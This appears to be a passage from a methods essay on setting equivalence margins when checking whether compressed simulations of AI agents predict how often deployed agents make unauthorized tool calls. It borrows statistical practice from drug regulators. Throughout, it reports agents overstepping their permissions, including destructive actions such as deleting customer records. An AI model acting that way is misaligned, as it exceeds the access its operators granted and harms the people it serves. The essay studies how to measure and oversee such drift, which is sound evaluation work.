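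The two directions can also have different limits. If compressed runs predict too few unauthorized actions, nobody will be available to check the extra ones that occur. If they predict too many, the operator may hire reviewers it does not need or reject a good agent. An operator that could accept 20 predicted actions that never happen would set the limits at −0.5 and +1.0 points. Week 12 would then pass, because the compressed runs predict too many actions there. The whole curve would still fail, because the intervals for weeks 2, 4 and 6 extend below −0.5.

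### Precedents in psychology and medicine

Psychologists call the smallest difference that matters the smallest effect size of interest. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, describes several ways to find it, one of which is to ask what people can notice. For example, researchers who suspected that women's faces redden during the fertile phase as a signal to men found a slight reddening in 22 women, but the change was too small to see with the naked eye and therefore too small to support their theory.

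Another way to set the margin is to ask people whether they have changed. In a study by Anvari and Lakens, people completed a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart. Those who felt their mood had changed "a little" had scores that moved by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones, which suggests a margin of about 0.3. A laboratory could similarly show operators the logs from two different weeks of an agent's work and ask whether they would supervise the agent differently in the second week.

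A third option is a cost-benefit analysis. Lakens cites one for a training course for drivers aged 75 or older. The course costs $247.50, the drivers have a 7.1% chance of an accident, and an accident costs $22,000. The analysis found that training all of them would be worthwhile if it cut their risk of a collision by 25%. Based on those three figures alone, the course would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 16%, so the 25% must depend on other assumptions. Anyone who derives a margin from costs should publish all of them so that others can check the result.

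Lakens also describes a method that sets the limit without regard to consequences, at the effect that an earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a study of 20 people, that effect is 0.36 standard deviations. The method gives later researchers a target when the original researchers didn't specify one, but Lakens calls it arbitrary. A larger original study would have produced a smaller limit even though the stakes were the same.

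Drug regulators have long experience with margins based on consequences. When it would be unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo, a company compares its new drug with an established one and has to rule out too large a loss of benefit. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) defines two margins for this purpose:

- M1 is the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials.
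- M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that is clinically acceptable. It is a matter of judgment, but it can never exceed M1.

The FDA illustrates both with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, the established drug had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.1. The agency used the more cautious 2.1 as M1. It decided a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

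*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) quotes similar requirements from ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics. The margin should be the largest clinically acceptable difference and smaller than the established drug's advantage in earlier trials.

The margin for drift comparisons has a similar ceiling. If the deployments in the running example started at 1.0%, they drifted by 1.2 points in 12 weeks, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.52. With a margin above 0.88 points, compressed runs might pass even if the agent did not drift at all in them. The 0.5-point margin is low enough to avoid this. If the real drift were only 0.88 points, compressed runs within the margin would still reproduce at least 43% of it.

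However, preserving a share of an effect doesn't make the loss acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a large loss may be unacceptable even when the established drug has a large benefit. Similarly, if an agent's rate of unauthorized calls rose by 10 percentage points, compressed runs that reproduced half of the rise would miss 100 unauthorized calls a week.

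The EMA asks for a clinical justification for any claim that two treatments are equivalent. For safety outcomes, the justification could be an acceptable increase in risk. The agency usually requires the same limit in both directions, and it strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact. It also asks for 95% intervals, and the running example would fail that stricter standard even at a margin of 0.6 points.

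The two agencies differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may accept a larger M2 if a trial shows that the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. The EMA does not allow companies to use expected advantages as a reason to widen the margin during planning. The EMA's position suits compressed runs better, because their speed and low cost do not reduce the harm from a wrong prediction.

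The EMA says it is poor practice to replace a justified margin with an arbitrary one because no feasible trial could meet the justified margin. The company should instead acknowledge that it cannot show equivalence. A laboratory with the running example's data would be in that position if its operator needed a margin of 0.25 points.

EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to the second of the FDA's margins, M2, in its comments on the agency's draft. It said that the choice of how much benefit to preserve is subjective and often poorly understood, and proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. That may be reasonable when the only question is whether the drug has any effect, but in a drift comparison it would allow compressed runs to pass even if they reproduced only a small part of the real drift. The FDA says that its methods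 rarely support a claim that two drugs are equivalent, and that the margin for such a claim will usually be smaller than M2.

### Tolerances for AI agents

If a developer had published a maximum rate of unauthorized actions, in a safety framework or in the system card that accompanies a model, a laboratory could derive its margin from that. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a formal way to write such limits. A contract lists hard constraints, which an agent must never violate, such as a ban on certain tools. It also lists soft constraints, such as a professional tone, which the agent may violate briefly. Three numbers define the tolerance:

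- p is the minimum probability that the agent meets each guarantee throughout a session. Bhardwaj recommends at least 0.99 for safety-critical agents and suggests that 0.90 may be enough for advisory ones.
- δ is the share of soft constraints that the agent may violate at any step. A δ of 0.1 allows 10%.
- k is the number of steps that the agent has to recover if it exceeds δ.

Bhardwaj's δ measures distance from a specification, while δ in the earlier formulas was the difference between two averages. Bhardwaj's δ still limits the gap between two curves, because two agents that both satisfy at least 90% of their soft constraints can differ by at most 10 points. But two agents can be within 10 points of each other and both exceed the tolerance, as when they satisfy 70% and 75% of their soft constraints.

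Unauthorized tool calls would probably count as violations of a hard constraint, which δ does not cover. If 2.2% of calls by the agent in the running example were unauthorized and calls were independent, only about 11% of sessions with 100 calls would contain no violation. Raising that share to 99% would require an unauthorized-call rate of about 0.01%.

Bhardwaj leaves the harder choice of how much drift to tolerate to the people who deploy the agent. They set the thresholds for mild and significant drift, and they supply the maximum tolerable drift used in the formula for how strongly to enforce a contract. In experiments on seven models, contracts kept drift below 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale combines rule violations with changes in the agent's mix of actions, using weights that depend on the application, so 0.27 does not correspond to any particular amount of harm.

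### When the cost of a point is unclear

The weak part of the 0.5-point margin is the limit of ten extra unauthorized actions, which doesn't account for severity. Ten actions could all be harmless file searches, or they could include deleting a database. A small change in the limit can also change the verdict, and few operators could explain why ten extra actions are tolerable but 12 are not. If the reviewers could handle 12, the margin would be 0.6 points and the running example would pass at week 12.

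Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively. A test against a fixed margin suits a decision maker whose loss depends only on whether the true difference is above or below that margin. Most losses are more gradual. For example, an eleventh unauthorized action usually does about as much harm as the tenth. Koobs and Koning propose reporting a data-supported upper limit on the difference instead.

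Some decisions do have a threshold. A review team has a fixed number of hours, and a service contract may impose a penalty above a certain error rate. Where the harm is gradual, a laboratory can still estimate a plausible range for the limit and report the verdict across that range. If operators' answers ranged from 5 to 20 extra actions a week, the week-12 result would be inconclusive for limits up to 11 and equivalent from 12 upward. A reader with a firm view of the limit could then find the verdict that applies to it.

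Better evidence can narrow the range. The EMA recommends looking at earlier trials in which a difference of a known size did or did not matter, and consulting experts and patients' representatives. For agents, incident reports and interviews with operators could serve the same purpose. The laboratory could also set separate margins for minor and severe actions and require the curves to pass both tests.

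The score also has to register the harm. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity, and the EMA warns that treatments look more alike than they are when a trial lacks it. If a labeler missed half of all unauthorized calls, ten extra calls would be counted as five, and the margin on the measured score would have to shrink to 0.25 points. A laboratory could check for this by adding an agent deliberately altered to overstep its permissions more often. If the comparison doesn't detect a difference between the altered agent and the original, a finding of equivalence is weak evidence that two agents behave alike.

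### Rare harms

A margin for severe harms may be easy to justify but almost impossible to test, because even a test that finds no harm can't rule out a low rate. By the rule of three, if an event does not happen in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. This follows because an event with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never happening in n trials, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

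Suppose an operator will accept at most one destructive action, such as deleting a customer's records, per 100,000 tool calls. To show that an agent meets this limit, a laboratory would need about 300,000 calls without a destructive action. One deployment would take almost three years to make that many calls, but the running example's 16 deployments would make 384,000 in 12 weeks, which seems sufficient.

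That calculation assumes that every call carries the same independent risk. If destructive actions occur mainly in a few deployments, the number of deployments matters more than the number of calls. If 16 deployments ran for 12 weeks without a destructive action, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of all deployments would have one in that time. Getting that upper bound below 1% would take about 300 deployments without a destructive action.

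A wider margin would not help, because the operator still could not accept the harm. The laboratory can test a more common failure, such as any unauthorized call, but then the link between the score and the harm is again uncertain. The laboratory should say plainly that the equivalence test does not cover destructive actions, and look for other evidence about them, such as results from tests designed to elicit them.

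### Equivalent curves can both be unsafe

If 10.0% of calls were unauthorized in deployments and 9.8% in compressed runs, the two could be equivalent at a margin of 0.5 points. The compressed runs would be accurate, but the agent would still make 200 unauthorized calls a week. Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe the same problem with drugs. A new drug can keep the required share of an established drug's benefit but still provide less than the smallest benefit that matters to patients.

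An operator therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a margin. Suppose the limit is an average of 3%, or 60 unauthorized actions a week. The running example's deployments meet this limit because they average 2.2%, and the upper end of the 90% interval for that average is 2.46%. But the limit applies only to the average, and about 9% of individual deployments would exceed 3% at week 12 if scores follow a normal distribution. An operator who wants to protect every customer would also need a limit for individual deployments.

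When a laboratory uses compressed runs to predict how a new version will behave, it has to add the margin to its estimate before comparing it with the absolute limit. Suppose earlier tests established that compressed and real averages differ by less than 0.5 points, and 20 compressed runs of the new version average 2.5% with the same spread as before. The upper end of the 90% interval is 2.58%. The real average could be up to 0.5 points higher, or 3.08%, so the laboratory can't promise that the new version will stay below the 3% limit. A wider margin makes compressed runs easier to validate but their predictions less useful.

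### Small accepted differences add up

An agent may get steadily worse even if each version is acceptably close to the last. Suppose a laboratory accepts a new version if its rate of unauthorized calls is less than 0.5 points above the previous version's. It uses 20 compressed runs of each version, and the standard deviation is 0.2 points, as in the running example. A version that is truly 0.3 points worse than the last would pass about 93% of the time. Five such versions in a row would all pass about 70% of the time if every comparison used new runs. The rate would then have risen by 1.5 points, or 30 actions a week, although the operator could tolerate only ten.

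Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials to see how often it leads to the approval of an ineffective drug. The first trial in each series compared a drug with a placebo. Each later trial compared a new drug with an approved one and required it to keep at least half of the approved drug's benefit. When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, fewer than 1% of series led to the approval of an ineffective drug in most settings, and 6% did in the worst setting.

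The results were much worse when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from one trial to the next. Up to 16.3% of series approved an ineffective drug, and larger trials helped less. In one setting where new drugs also tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, the figure was 23%. Those conditions resemble agent development more closely, because developers usually build each version from the last and users' tasks keep changing.

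The risk also arises outside simulations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of this risk for stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) when researchers test each generation only against the previous one and allow some loss each time. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that margins do not prevent treatments from getting worse on average. It notes that companies may set wide margins to avoid the cost of large trials.

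Bhardwaj finds that tolerances also add up when several agents work in a chain. If each of five agents may drift by 0.02 and each of the four handoffs between them adds 0.01, the whole chain may drift by up to 0.14. A laboratory could plan for this by dividing one overall margin among the steps. With five steps, however, each would get a margin of 0.1 points instead of 0.5, and the same precision relative to the margin would take 25 times as many runs.

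Using a fixed reference takes fewer resources. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the established drug's original placebo-controlled trials. For agents, the laboratory would compare every new version with the first version it accepted, using the full 0.5-point margin. The fifth version in the example above is 1.5 points worse than the first, so it would almost certainly fail.

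The laboratory should rerun the first version on current tasks, since that version's old curve may reflect easier work. If the supplier has withdrawn the underlying model, the laboratory can instead compare new versions with the last one it tested alongside the first, and reduce the margin accordingly. For example, if the data show that this later version could be up to 0.2 points worse than the first, a margin of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.3. The laboratory should also check each new simulator against deployments, because a series of simulators checked only against their predecessors could drift far from real use without failing a single test.

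## Can run-to-run noise set the margin?

To base a margin on safety, an operator has to know how many extra unauthorized actions are too many. Many operators won't know, but any laboratory can run the same agent several times under the same conditions and measure how much its score varies. The argument for using this run-to-run noise as the margin is that it's unreasonable to require a compressed experiment to match a deployment more closely than a rerun of that deployment would. If two runs of one agent often end 0.3 points apart, a compressed run that ends 0.3 points from the deployment is about as close as a rerun would be.

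The margin is then a multiple of the noise:

Δ = k × σ_run

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between repeated runs, and k is a multiplier the laboratory chooses in advance. In the running example, the compressed runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points at week 12. If all of that is run-to-run noise and k is 1.5, the margin is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. If scores are normally distributed, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 0.3 points about 29% of the time.

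The running example fails with this 0.3-point margin because its 90% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.57 points. The result is inconclusive, since the true difference may still be below 0.3. The interval extends 0.27 points on either side of the observed difference, so with an interval this wide, the example could pass only if the two observed averages were within 0.03 points of each other. Even if the true averages were identical, a study of this size would pass only about one time in five. If k were 3, the margin would be 0.6 points and the same data would pass.

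The argument also has a gap, because it is about single runs, while the equivalence test compares averages. Two averages of 100 runs each would typically differ by only about 0.03 points, far less than two single runs would. Averaging over many runs reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. If compressed runs understated the rate by 0.3 points, an operator with 16 deployments of 2,000 calls each would face 96 more unauthorized actions per week than predicted.

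### Where the noise comes from

Run-to-run noise has at least four sources. The model chooses its words partly at random (sampling). The order of tasks affects what the agent remembers when it reaches the later ones. Tools return different search results or error messages from one day to the next. The grader may label the same action differently on a second reading. A laboratory can separate these sources by letting them vary one at a time:

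1. Grade the same transcripts several times, so that only the grader varies.
2. Rerun the agent on the same tasks in the same order, with tools that always give the same response to the same call. This adds sampling.
3. Let the tool responses vary as they do in real use.
4. Shuffle the task order as well.

The table shows invented results that combine to give the running example's 0.2 points. Each source's share comes from the increase in variance, because variances add, unlike standard deviations.

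| What varies | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of the total from the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0.06 points | 0.0036 | 9% |
| Grader and sampling | 0.14 points | 0.0196 | 40% |
| Grader, sampling and tools | 0.16 points | 0.0256 | 15% |
| All four | 0.20 points | 0.0400 | 36% |

Grader noise should not count toward the margin, because it comes from the measurement, not the agent. If it did count, a laboratory could widen its margin by using a careless grader. Leaving it out lowers the margin here from 0.30 to 0.29 points. Counting only sampling noise would lower it to 0.19.

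These shares are hard to estimate. With 20 repeats at each step, the 95% interval for the 0.16 in the third row would run from about 0.12 to 0.23, so the laboratory could not tell whether tools added any noise. The sources of noise may also interact. If an agent has memory, one random choice in the first week can change what it does in every later week, and the effect of that choice may depend on which tasks come next.

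*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) varied some of these conditions separately. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt 20 or 30 times. The measure was the number of different answers divided by the number of runs.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 57% | 27% |
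| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

Some variation remained at temperature 0, as in the puzzle experiment by Guo and colleagues. The figures can't be used to set a margin for unauthorized calls, because any change of wording counts as a different answer. Two refusals in different words would count as different, even though the agent behaved the same way both times.

### Effect sizes in drug stability studies

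Drug researchers have used noise to set margins when they could not base them on safety. In an accelerated stability study, the rate at which a drug degrades in heat is hard to relate to the product's specifications, and therefore to its safety and effectiveness. One proposal for such studies sets the margin as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, so a maximum effect size of 1.5 means a margin of 1.5 standard deviations. Under the proposal, subject experts would still help set the maximum.

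The earlier comparison of degradation slopes shows how much the choice of limit matters. Sidor and colleagues used a margin of 1% per month, which was 3.2 times the standard deviation of a single lot's slope (about 0.31%). A limit of 1.5 standard deviations would have given a margin of 0.47% per month, making the interval of 0.05% to 0.81% inconclusive. Passing would have required a limit of at least 2.6 standard deviations.

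An effect-size margin lets a laboratory plan its study before it knows how noisy the scores are. With a margin of 1.5 standard deviations, three curves per group are too few to pass the equivalence test, as three lots were in Burdick's case. Four per group can pass if both groups are equally variable, but only if their observed averages are almost equal.

The reason for setting the margin from noise applies to only some drift scores. Nobody knows how much harm follows when an agent's answers move 0.1 further from their baseline in embedding distance, so a noise-based margin may be the best available for that score. But operators can count and review unauthorized tool calls and estimate what they cost, so a laboratory that uses noise to set the margin for this score is ignoring better information.

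### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

The FDA also widens its limits for generic drugs when the original drug produces very different blood levels in the same person from one dose to the next. For such drugs, a company would need a very large study to fit the usual confidence interval between 80% and 125%. *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products* (Schuirmann, 2023) describes the alternative, called reference-scaled average bioequivalence.

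The calculation uses logarithms of blood levels. Write μ_T for the average of the test product (the generic), μ_R for the average of the reference product (the original), and σ_R for the standard deviation when one person takes the reference product repeatedly. The ordinary rule requires the difference between μ_T and μ_R to be less than ln 1.25, or 0.223, in either direction. The scaled rule is:

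|μ_T − μ_R| < 0.223 × σ_R / 0.25

This is a noise-scaled margin with k of about 0.89. It takes effect when the estimate of σ_R reaches 0.294, which corresponds to a 30% coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the average).

| σ_R | Coefficient of variation | Limits for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 80% to 125% |
| 0.294 | 30% | 77% to 130% |
| 0.40 | 42% | 70% to 143% |
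| 0.50 | 53% | 64% to 156% |

The wide limits come with a second condition. The observed ratio of the two averages must still lie between 80% and 125%, however variable the drug is. A company with a highly variable drug can therefore pass with a less precise estimate, but not with a large observed difference.

The FDA's December 2022 draft guidance gives the same threshold, constant (0.25) and limit on the observed ratio. The final version, the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), also covers highly variable drugs. In its guidance on one such drug, progesterone, the FDA (2012, last revised October 2025) tells companies to provide evidence of at least 30% variability in the reference product if they use scaling.

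Schuirmann justifies the wider limits by the reference drug's history. Clinical trials found the drug safe and effective even though patients' blood levels varied widely, so patients must tolerate a wide range of levels. An erratic agent usually has no such record of safety. An operator might make a similar argument if an agent's rate had varied between 1% and 4% for a year without causing harm, but the lack of harm, rather than the noise, would be the evidence for a wider margin.

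The rule also depends on measuring the reference product's noise separately from the generic's. Each volunteer takes the reference product at least twice, for example in the order test, reference, reference, so that the company can estimate σ_R. An ordinary two-period study would mix in the generic's variability, which is not evidence of what patients tolerate. The 0.2 points in the running example come from the compressed runs, which correspond to the generic. By the FDA's logic, the laboratory should measure the noise of the deployments instead.

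Run-to-run noise is difficult to measure in a real deployment, because the deployment happens only once. A laboratory could give a second copy of the agent the same incoming requests in a sandbox, where its actions have no real effect. But users would respond only to the deployed agent, so the two histories would gradually diverge for reasons other than noise.

The noise of 0.2 points is an estimate, but the laboratory's simple calculation treats it as exact. The FDA's method accounts for uncertainty in σ_R as well as in the averages by calculating an upper 95% confidence bound for (μ_T − μ_R)² − 0.797σ_R² and requiring it to be no higher than zero.

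For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in blood level can cause harm, the FDA tightens the limits when the drug varies little within a person, as these drugs usually do. At a σ_R of 0.10 the scaled limits are 90% to 111%, and at 0.05 they are about 95% to 105%. The generic must still meet the ordinary limits, so noise can never widen them beyond 80% to 125%. The company must also show that the generic's variability is less than 2.5 times the reference product's. The FDA decides from the medical risk whether noise may widen a limit or only narrow it, and an agent whose mistakes could do serious harm would call for limits that noise can only narrow.

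### The noise figure depends on the study

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, the standard deviation of the drift rate over four runs ranged from 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points across models. Multiplying these values by a k of 1.5 would give margins of 0.9 to 2.9 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would get the widest margin, and it also overstepped its permissions most often, in 60.5% of runs.

Those rates are so stable because each one averages 648 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which gives a margin of 1.7 points. If *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* had used a tenth as many tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 3.5 points and the margin 5.2. The margin would be about three times as wide, even though the model and the harm from each unauthorized action would be the same.

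A laboratory could exploit this by scoring fewer tasks per run, which widens the margin, or by defining one "run" as the average of four repeats, which halves it. If the laboratory uses noise to set the margin at all, it should fix the number of tasks, the length of the scoring period and the definition of a run before it collects any data.

A few runs also give a poor estimate of noise. With four runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 1.1 points extends from about 0.6 to 4.1, so the margin could be anywhere from 0.9 to 6.2 points. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) used three independent runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether repetitive work changes agents' stated political attitudes. Three runs can show whether a result recurs, but the 95% interval for their standard deviation is even wider, from about half the estimate to six times it.

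The benchmark also covers only single sessions. An agent that works for 12 weeks carries its early mistakes and discoveries forward, so its runs may spread further apart over time. A margin based on noise would then widen just as users begin to check the agent less.

### Margins scaled to spread in AI research

Some recent AI papers have used a measure of spread to justify their margins. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score machine translations from 0 to 100. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others were inconsistent because they mixed passages from several systems. They set the margin at 3 points, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and partly because annotators typically disagree by more than 3 points.

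The standard deviation of 13 to 15 points measures how much scores differ across the whole set of translations, not the noise from scoring the same translation twice. A set that included more bad translations would have a larger standard deviation and a wider margin, even if the annotators were just as reliable.

Other results in the same study suggest that 3 points is not negligible. On consistent documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-4.1, and the ranking placed the two in separate groups. However, the main finding would still hold at any margin above 2.05 points, because the 90% interval for the difference between consistent and mixed documents runs from −2.05 to 0.04.

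Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared correlation scores for two kinds of probe, which are small models trained to read information from a larger model's internal activity. Choosing a different layer from among the best three changed the score by less than 0.015, and Carmichael doubled that tolerance to get a margin of 0.03. The tolerance measures how much one arbitrary choice in the analysis affects the result, but it does not show that a difference of 0.03 is unimportant.

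The thresholds in the same paper provide a better justification. The paper treats a correlation of at least 0.21 as healthy and one of 0.15 or less as a collapse, so a difference below 0.03 could not move a model from one category to the other.

### Erratic agents and steady ones

Like the envelope rule, a margin scaled to run-to-run noise favors erratic agents. If σ_run were 0.9 points, a k of 1.5 would give a margin of 1.35 points, more than the deployments' total drift of 1.2 points.

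One bad run can have a similar effect. Suppose one of the 20 compressed runs scores 4.5% instead of 2.5%. The average rises to 2.6%, so the gap from the deployments grows from 0.3 to 0.4 points. But the standard deviation also rises, from 0.2 to about 0.49, which widens the margin from 0.3 to 0.73. The 90% interval now runs from about 0.08 to 0.72, so the comparison that failed before now passes, even though the compressed runs have become less accurate and less consistent.

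The FDA anticipates this problem. In its draft, it tells companies that if they use scaling, they must ensure that extreme values do not inflate the estimate of variability. A cap on the observed difference would help too. If the laboratory had also required that difference to be no more than 0.3 points, the comparison with the bad run would have failed.

Very steady agents have the opposite problem, a margin that is too narrow. A laboratory that sets the temperature to 0 and records every tool response might reduce σ_run to 0.02 points. The margin would then be 0.03 points, or less than one action a week for a deployment that makes 2,000 calls a week. No operator would care about such a small difference, yet showing equivalence would take more than 1,000 deployments even if the observed averages were identical. The FDA's rule for highly variable drugs avoids this problem because it never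 narrows the ordinary limits.

### A floor instead of a margin

The margin is the amount of drift the operator can accept, which can be very different from the amount of run-to-run noise. Noise does limit what a study can show, so defenders of noise-based margins are right that a laboratory can't demand unlimited precision from noisy data. Nicholson draws a similar distinction with the idea of a variance budget, an allowance for how much variation is acceptable in a given application. Only 5% variation may be acceptable in generated financial figures, while much more may be acceptable in creative writing, even if the same model does both jobs with the same noise.

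A laboratory can therefore use noise to calculate the smallest margin that its data could satisfy. This floor is half the width of the 90% interval, or 0.27 points in the running example. The 0.5-point margin from the operator's staffing limit is above the floor, so the laboratory can test it and should not replace it with 0.3. The 0.25-point margin for the last four weeks is below the floor, so testing it would require more data.

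Run-to-run noise contributes little to this floor. Even if the compressed runs had no noise, the floor would fall only from 0.27 to 0.26 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation among the 16 deployments. Adding compressed runs would take few resources but would hardly lower the floor.

Run-to-run noise limits how accurately a laboratory can forecast a single run, however much data it has. With a σ_run of 0.2 points, a single run's score will land more than 0.39 points from the agent's true average about 5% of the time, even if the laboratory knows that average exactly. An operator who needs a more accurate forecast needs a less variable agent or a score averaged over a longer period.

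## Can variation between real deployments set the margin?

Two deployments of the same agent can drift very differently because they serve different users, receive different tasks and build up different memories. The argument for using these differences as the margin is that a compressed curve is as good a stand-in for a new deployment as another real deployment if it differs from the real curves by no more than they differ from one another. Without compressed runs, a developer would predict how the agent will behave for a new customer by looking at its existing deployments. If those often end up 0.8 points apart, none of them predicts the next one very precisely.

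Variation between real deployments is a better basis for the margin than run-to-run noise. A margin set this way covers the range of behavior that already occurs in real use, and a laboratory can't widen it by running sloppier experiments.

### Separating deployments from noise

A simple model splits each observed curve into three parts. For run j of deployment i at time t:

score = μ(t) + bᵢ(t) + eᵢⱼ(t)

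Here μ is the average curve of all deployments. The deployment effect bᵢ, with standard deviation σ_dep, is how far the average of many reruns of deployment i would lie from μ. The last term is run-to-run noise, with standard deviation σ_run. If the deployment effect and the noise are independent, the variance between observed curves is the sum of their variances.

At week 12 of the running example, the standard deviation is 0.6 points for the deployments and 0.2 for the compressed runs, which we can again treat as run-to-run noise. Subtracting the variances gives:

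σ_dep = √(0.6² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.57 points

With a multiplier of 1.5, the margin is 1.5 × 0.57 = 0.85 points. The subtraction assumes that real deployments are as noisy as compressed runs, but the margin isn't very sensitive to this. If the real noise were 0.3 points, the margin would be 0.78.

A laboratory can also estimate both variances from one experiment. Suppose it replays eight recorded histories five times each. The average variance among replays of the same history estimates σ_run². Five times the variance among the eight averages estimates σ_run² + 5σ_dep². If these come to 0.04 and 1.64, then σ_dep² is (1.64 − 0.04)/5 = 0.32, and σ_dep is again 0.57. The estimate of σ_dep will be too small if the replays don't preserve the differences between deployments, for example because compression makes every history look alike.

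### What a margin of 0.85 points allows

The running example's 90% interval of 0.03 to 0.57 points fits inside the ±0.85 margin. The intervals for the other five weeks also fit, the lowest of them reaching −0.77. The compressed runs therefore pass the equivalence test across the whole curve, even though their curve rises steadily while the deployments' curve levels off.

The margin is about as large as the typical gap between two randomly chosen deployments. Subtracting one deployment's score from another's doubles the variance, so the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.57 = 0.80 points without run-to-run noise and √2 × 0.6 = 0.85 with it. About a third of pairs would be more than 0.85 points apart.

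However, 0.85 points is a large error in an average. If compressed runs overstated the rate by that much, their average would be higher than the individual rates of 93% of deployments. If they understated it by that much, deployments would each make an average of 17 more unauthorized calls a week than predicted, and the operator in the earlier example could absorb only ten. Runs that reproduced only 0.35 of the deployments' 1.2 points of drift would be at the edge of the margin.

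### The FDA's rule for biosimilars

Drug regulators have tried a margin of this kind. Living cells produce biological drugs, so even the original product varies between production lots. A company that makes a biosimilar has to show that its version is highly similar to the original. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity* (2017), a draft for public comment, recommended an equivalence test for the properties that matter most to patients, with a margin of 1.5 × σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation among lots of the original product.

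The FDA wrote that the margin would ideally come from scientific knowledge or past experience, but that such a margin often isn't available for every important property. It gave three reasons for using variability instead: the biosimilar's values should tend to fall within the original's distribution, one formula could cover properties that vary by different amounts, and studies of a practical size would have enough power.

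The last reason largely explains the multiplier of 1.5. With ten lots of each product, a known σ_R and a true difference of σ_R/8, the test would pass at least 85% of the time. With a multiplier of 1, it would pass only about 40%.

The draft also restricted which data could set the margin. It called for at least ten lots of each product, and the original's lots had to represent its normal variability. Companies had to account for every lot they examined and leave out expired ones. The FDA discouraged pooling US lots with foreign versions of the drug, because the extra variability could widen the margin.

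The FDA's σ_R includes variation within lots as well as between them. Applied literally to the running example, the rule would use the full 0.6 points and give a margin of 0.90. But the agency warned that an imprecise measurement generally does not justify a wide margin, and told companies to improve the measurement or repeat it more often. A laboratory with noisy drift scores could similarly reduce the noise by scoring more tool calls.

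Industry groups objected to both the margin and the data requirements. BIO (2017), a biotechnology trade association, said the approach "seems arbitrary" because it assumed a true difference of at most σ_R/8, which may or may not matter to patients. It also pointed out that nobody knows the original's true variability. The Biosimilars Forum's *Comments to Draft Guidance* (2017) asked the FDA not to treat the test as a pass-or-fail tool and to allow foreign lots if companies could justify them.

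*Evaluating Analytical Similarity* (Brennan, 2017) reported similar complaints from Pfizer and a warning from an executive at the drug maker Sandoz that the method could reject true biosimilars at random. Another trade group, the Biosimilars Council, noted that the original product can change over time, which shifts the average a biosimilar must match. Agents have the same problem whenever a supplier updates the underlying model.

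When the FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018, it said that the comments had raised issues affecting the cost and efficiency of developing biosimilars, including the number of lots and the statistical methods (FDA, 2018). In *FDA Withdraws Guidance on Biosimilar Analytical Studies*, Mezher (2018) described the number of lots as one of the biggest sticking points. The FDA's announcement didn't mention the 1.5 multiplier, so the withdrawal is only weak evidence that the agency had come to see variability as the wrong basis for a margin.

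The disputed minimum of ten lots of the original product reappeared in the replacement draft of May 2019, as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Replaces Withdrawn Biosimilar Guidance With New One on Quality-Related Considerations*, although the minimum for the biosimilar fell to between six and ten. The FDA finalized that draft in September 2025. The final version drops the 1.5σ_R rule and features the quality-range check instead, though companies may still propose an equivalence test.

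### A similar rule for genetically modified crops

European food regulators also based equivalence limits on natural variation. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011) describes a method for checking whether a genetically modified (GM) crop has a normal composition. Researchers grow the crop alongside its conventional counterpart and several commercial varieties, then calculate limits meant to contain about 95% of the commercial varieties' averages. They judge the GM crop equivalent if its average is convincingly inside those limits.

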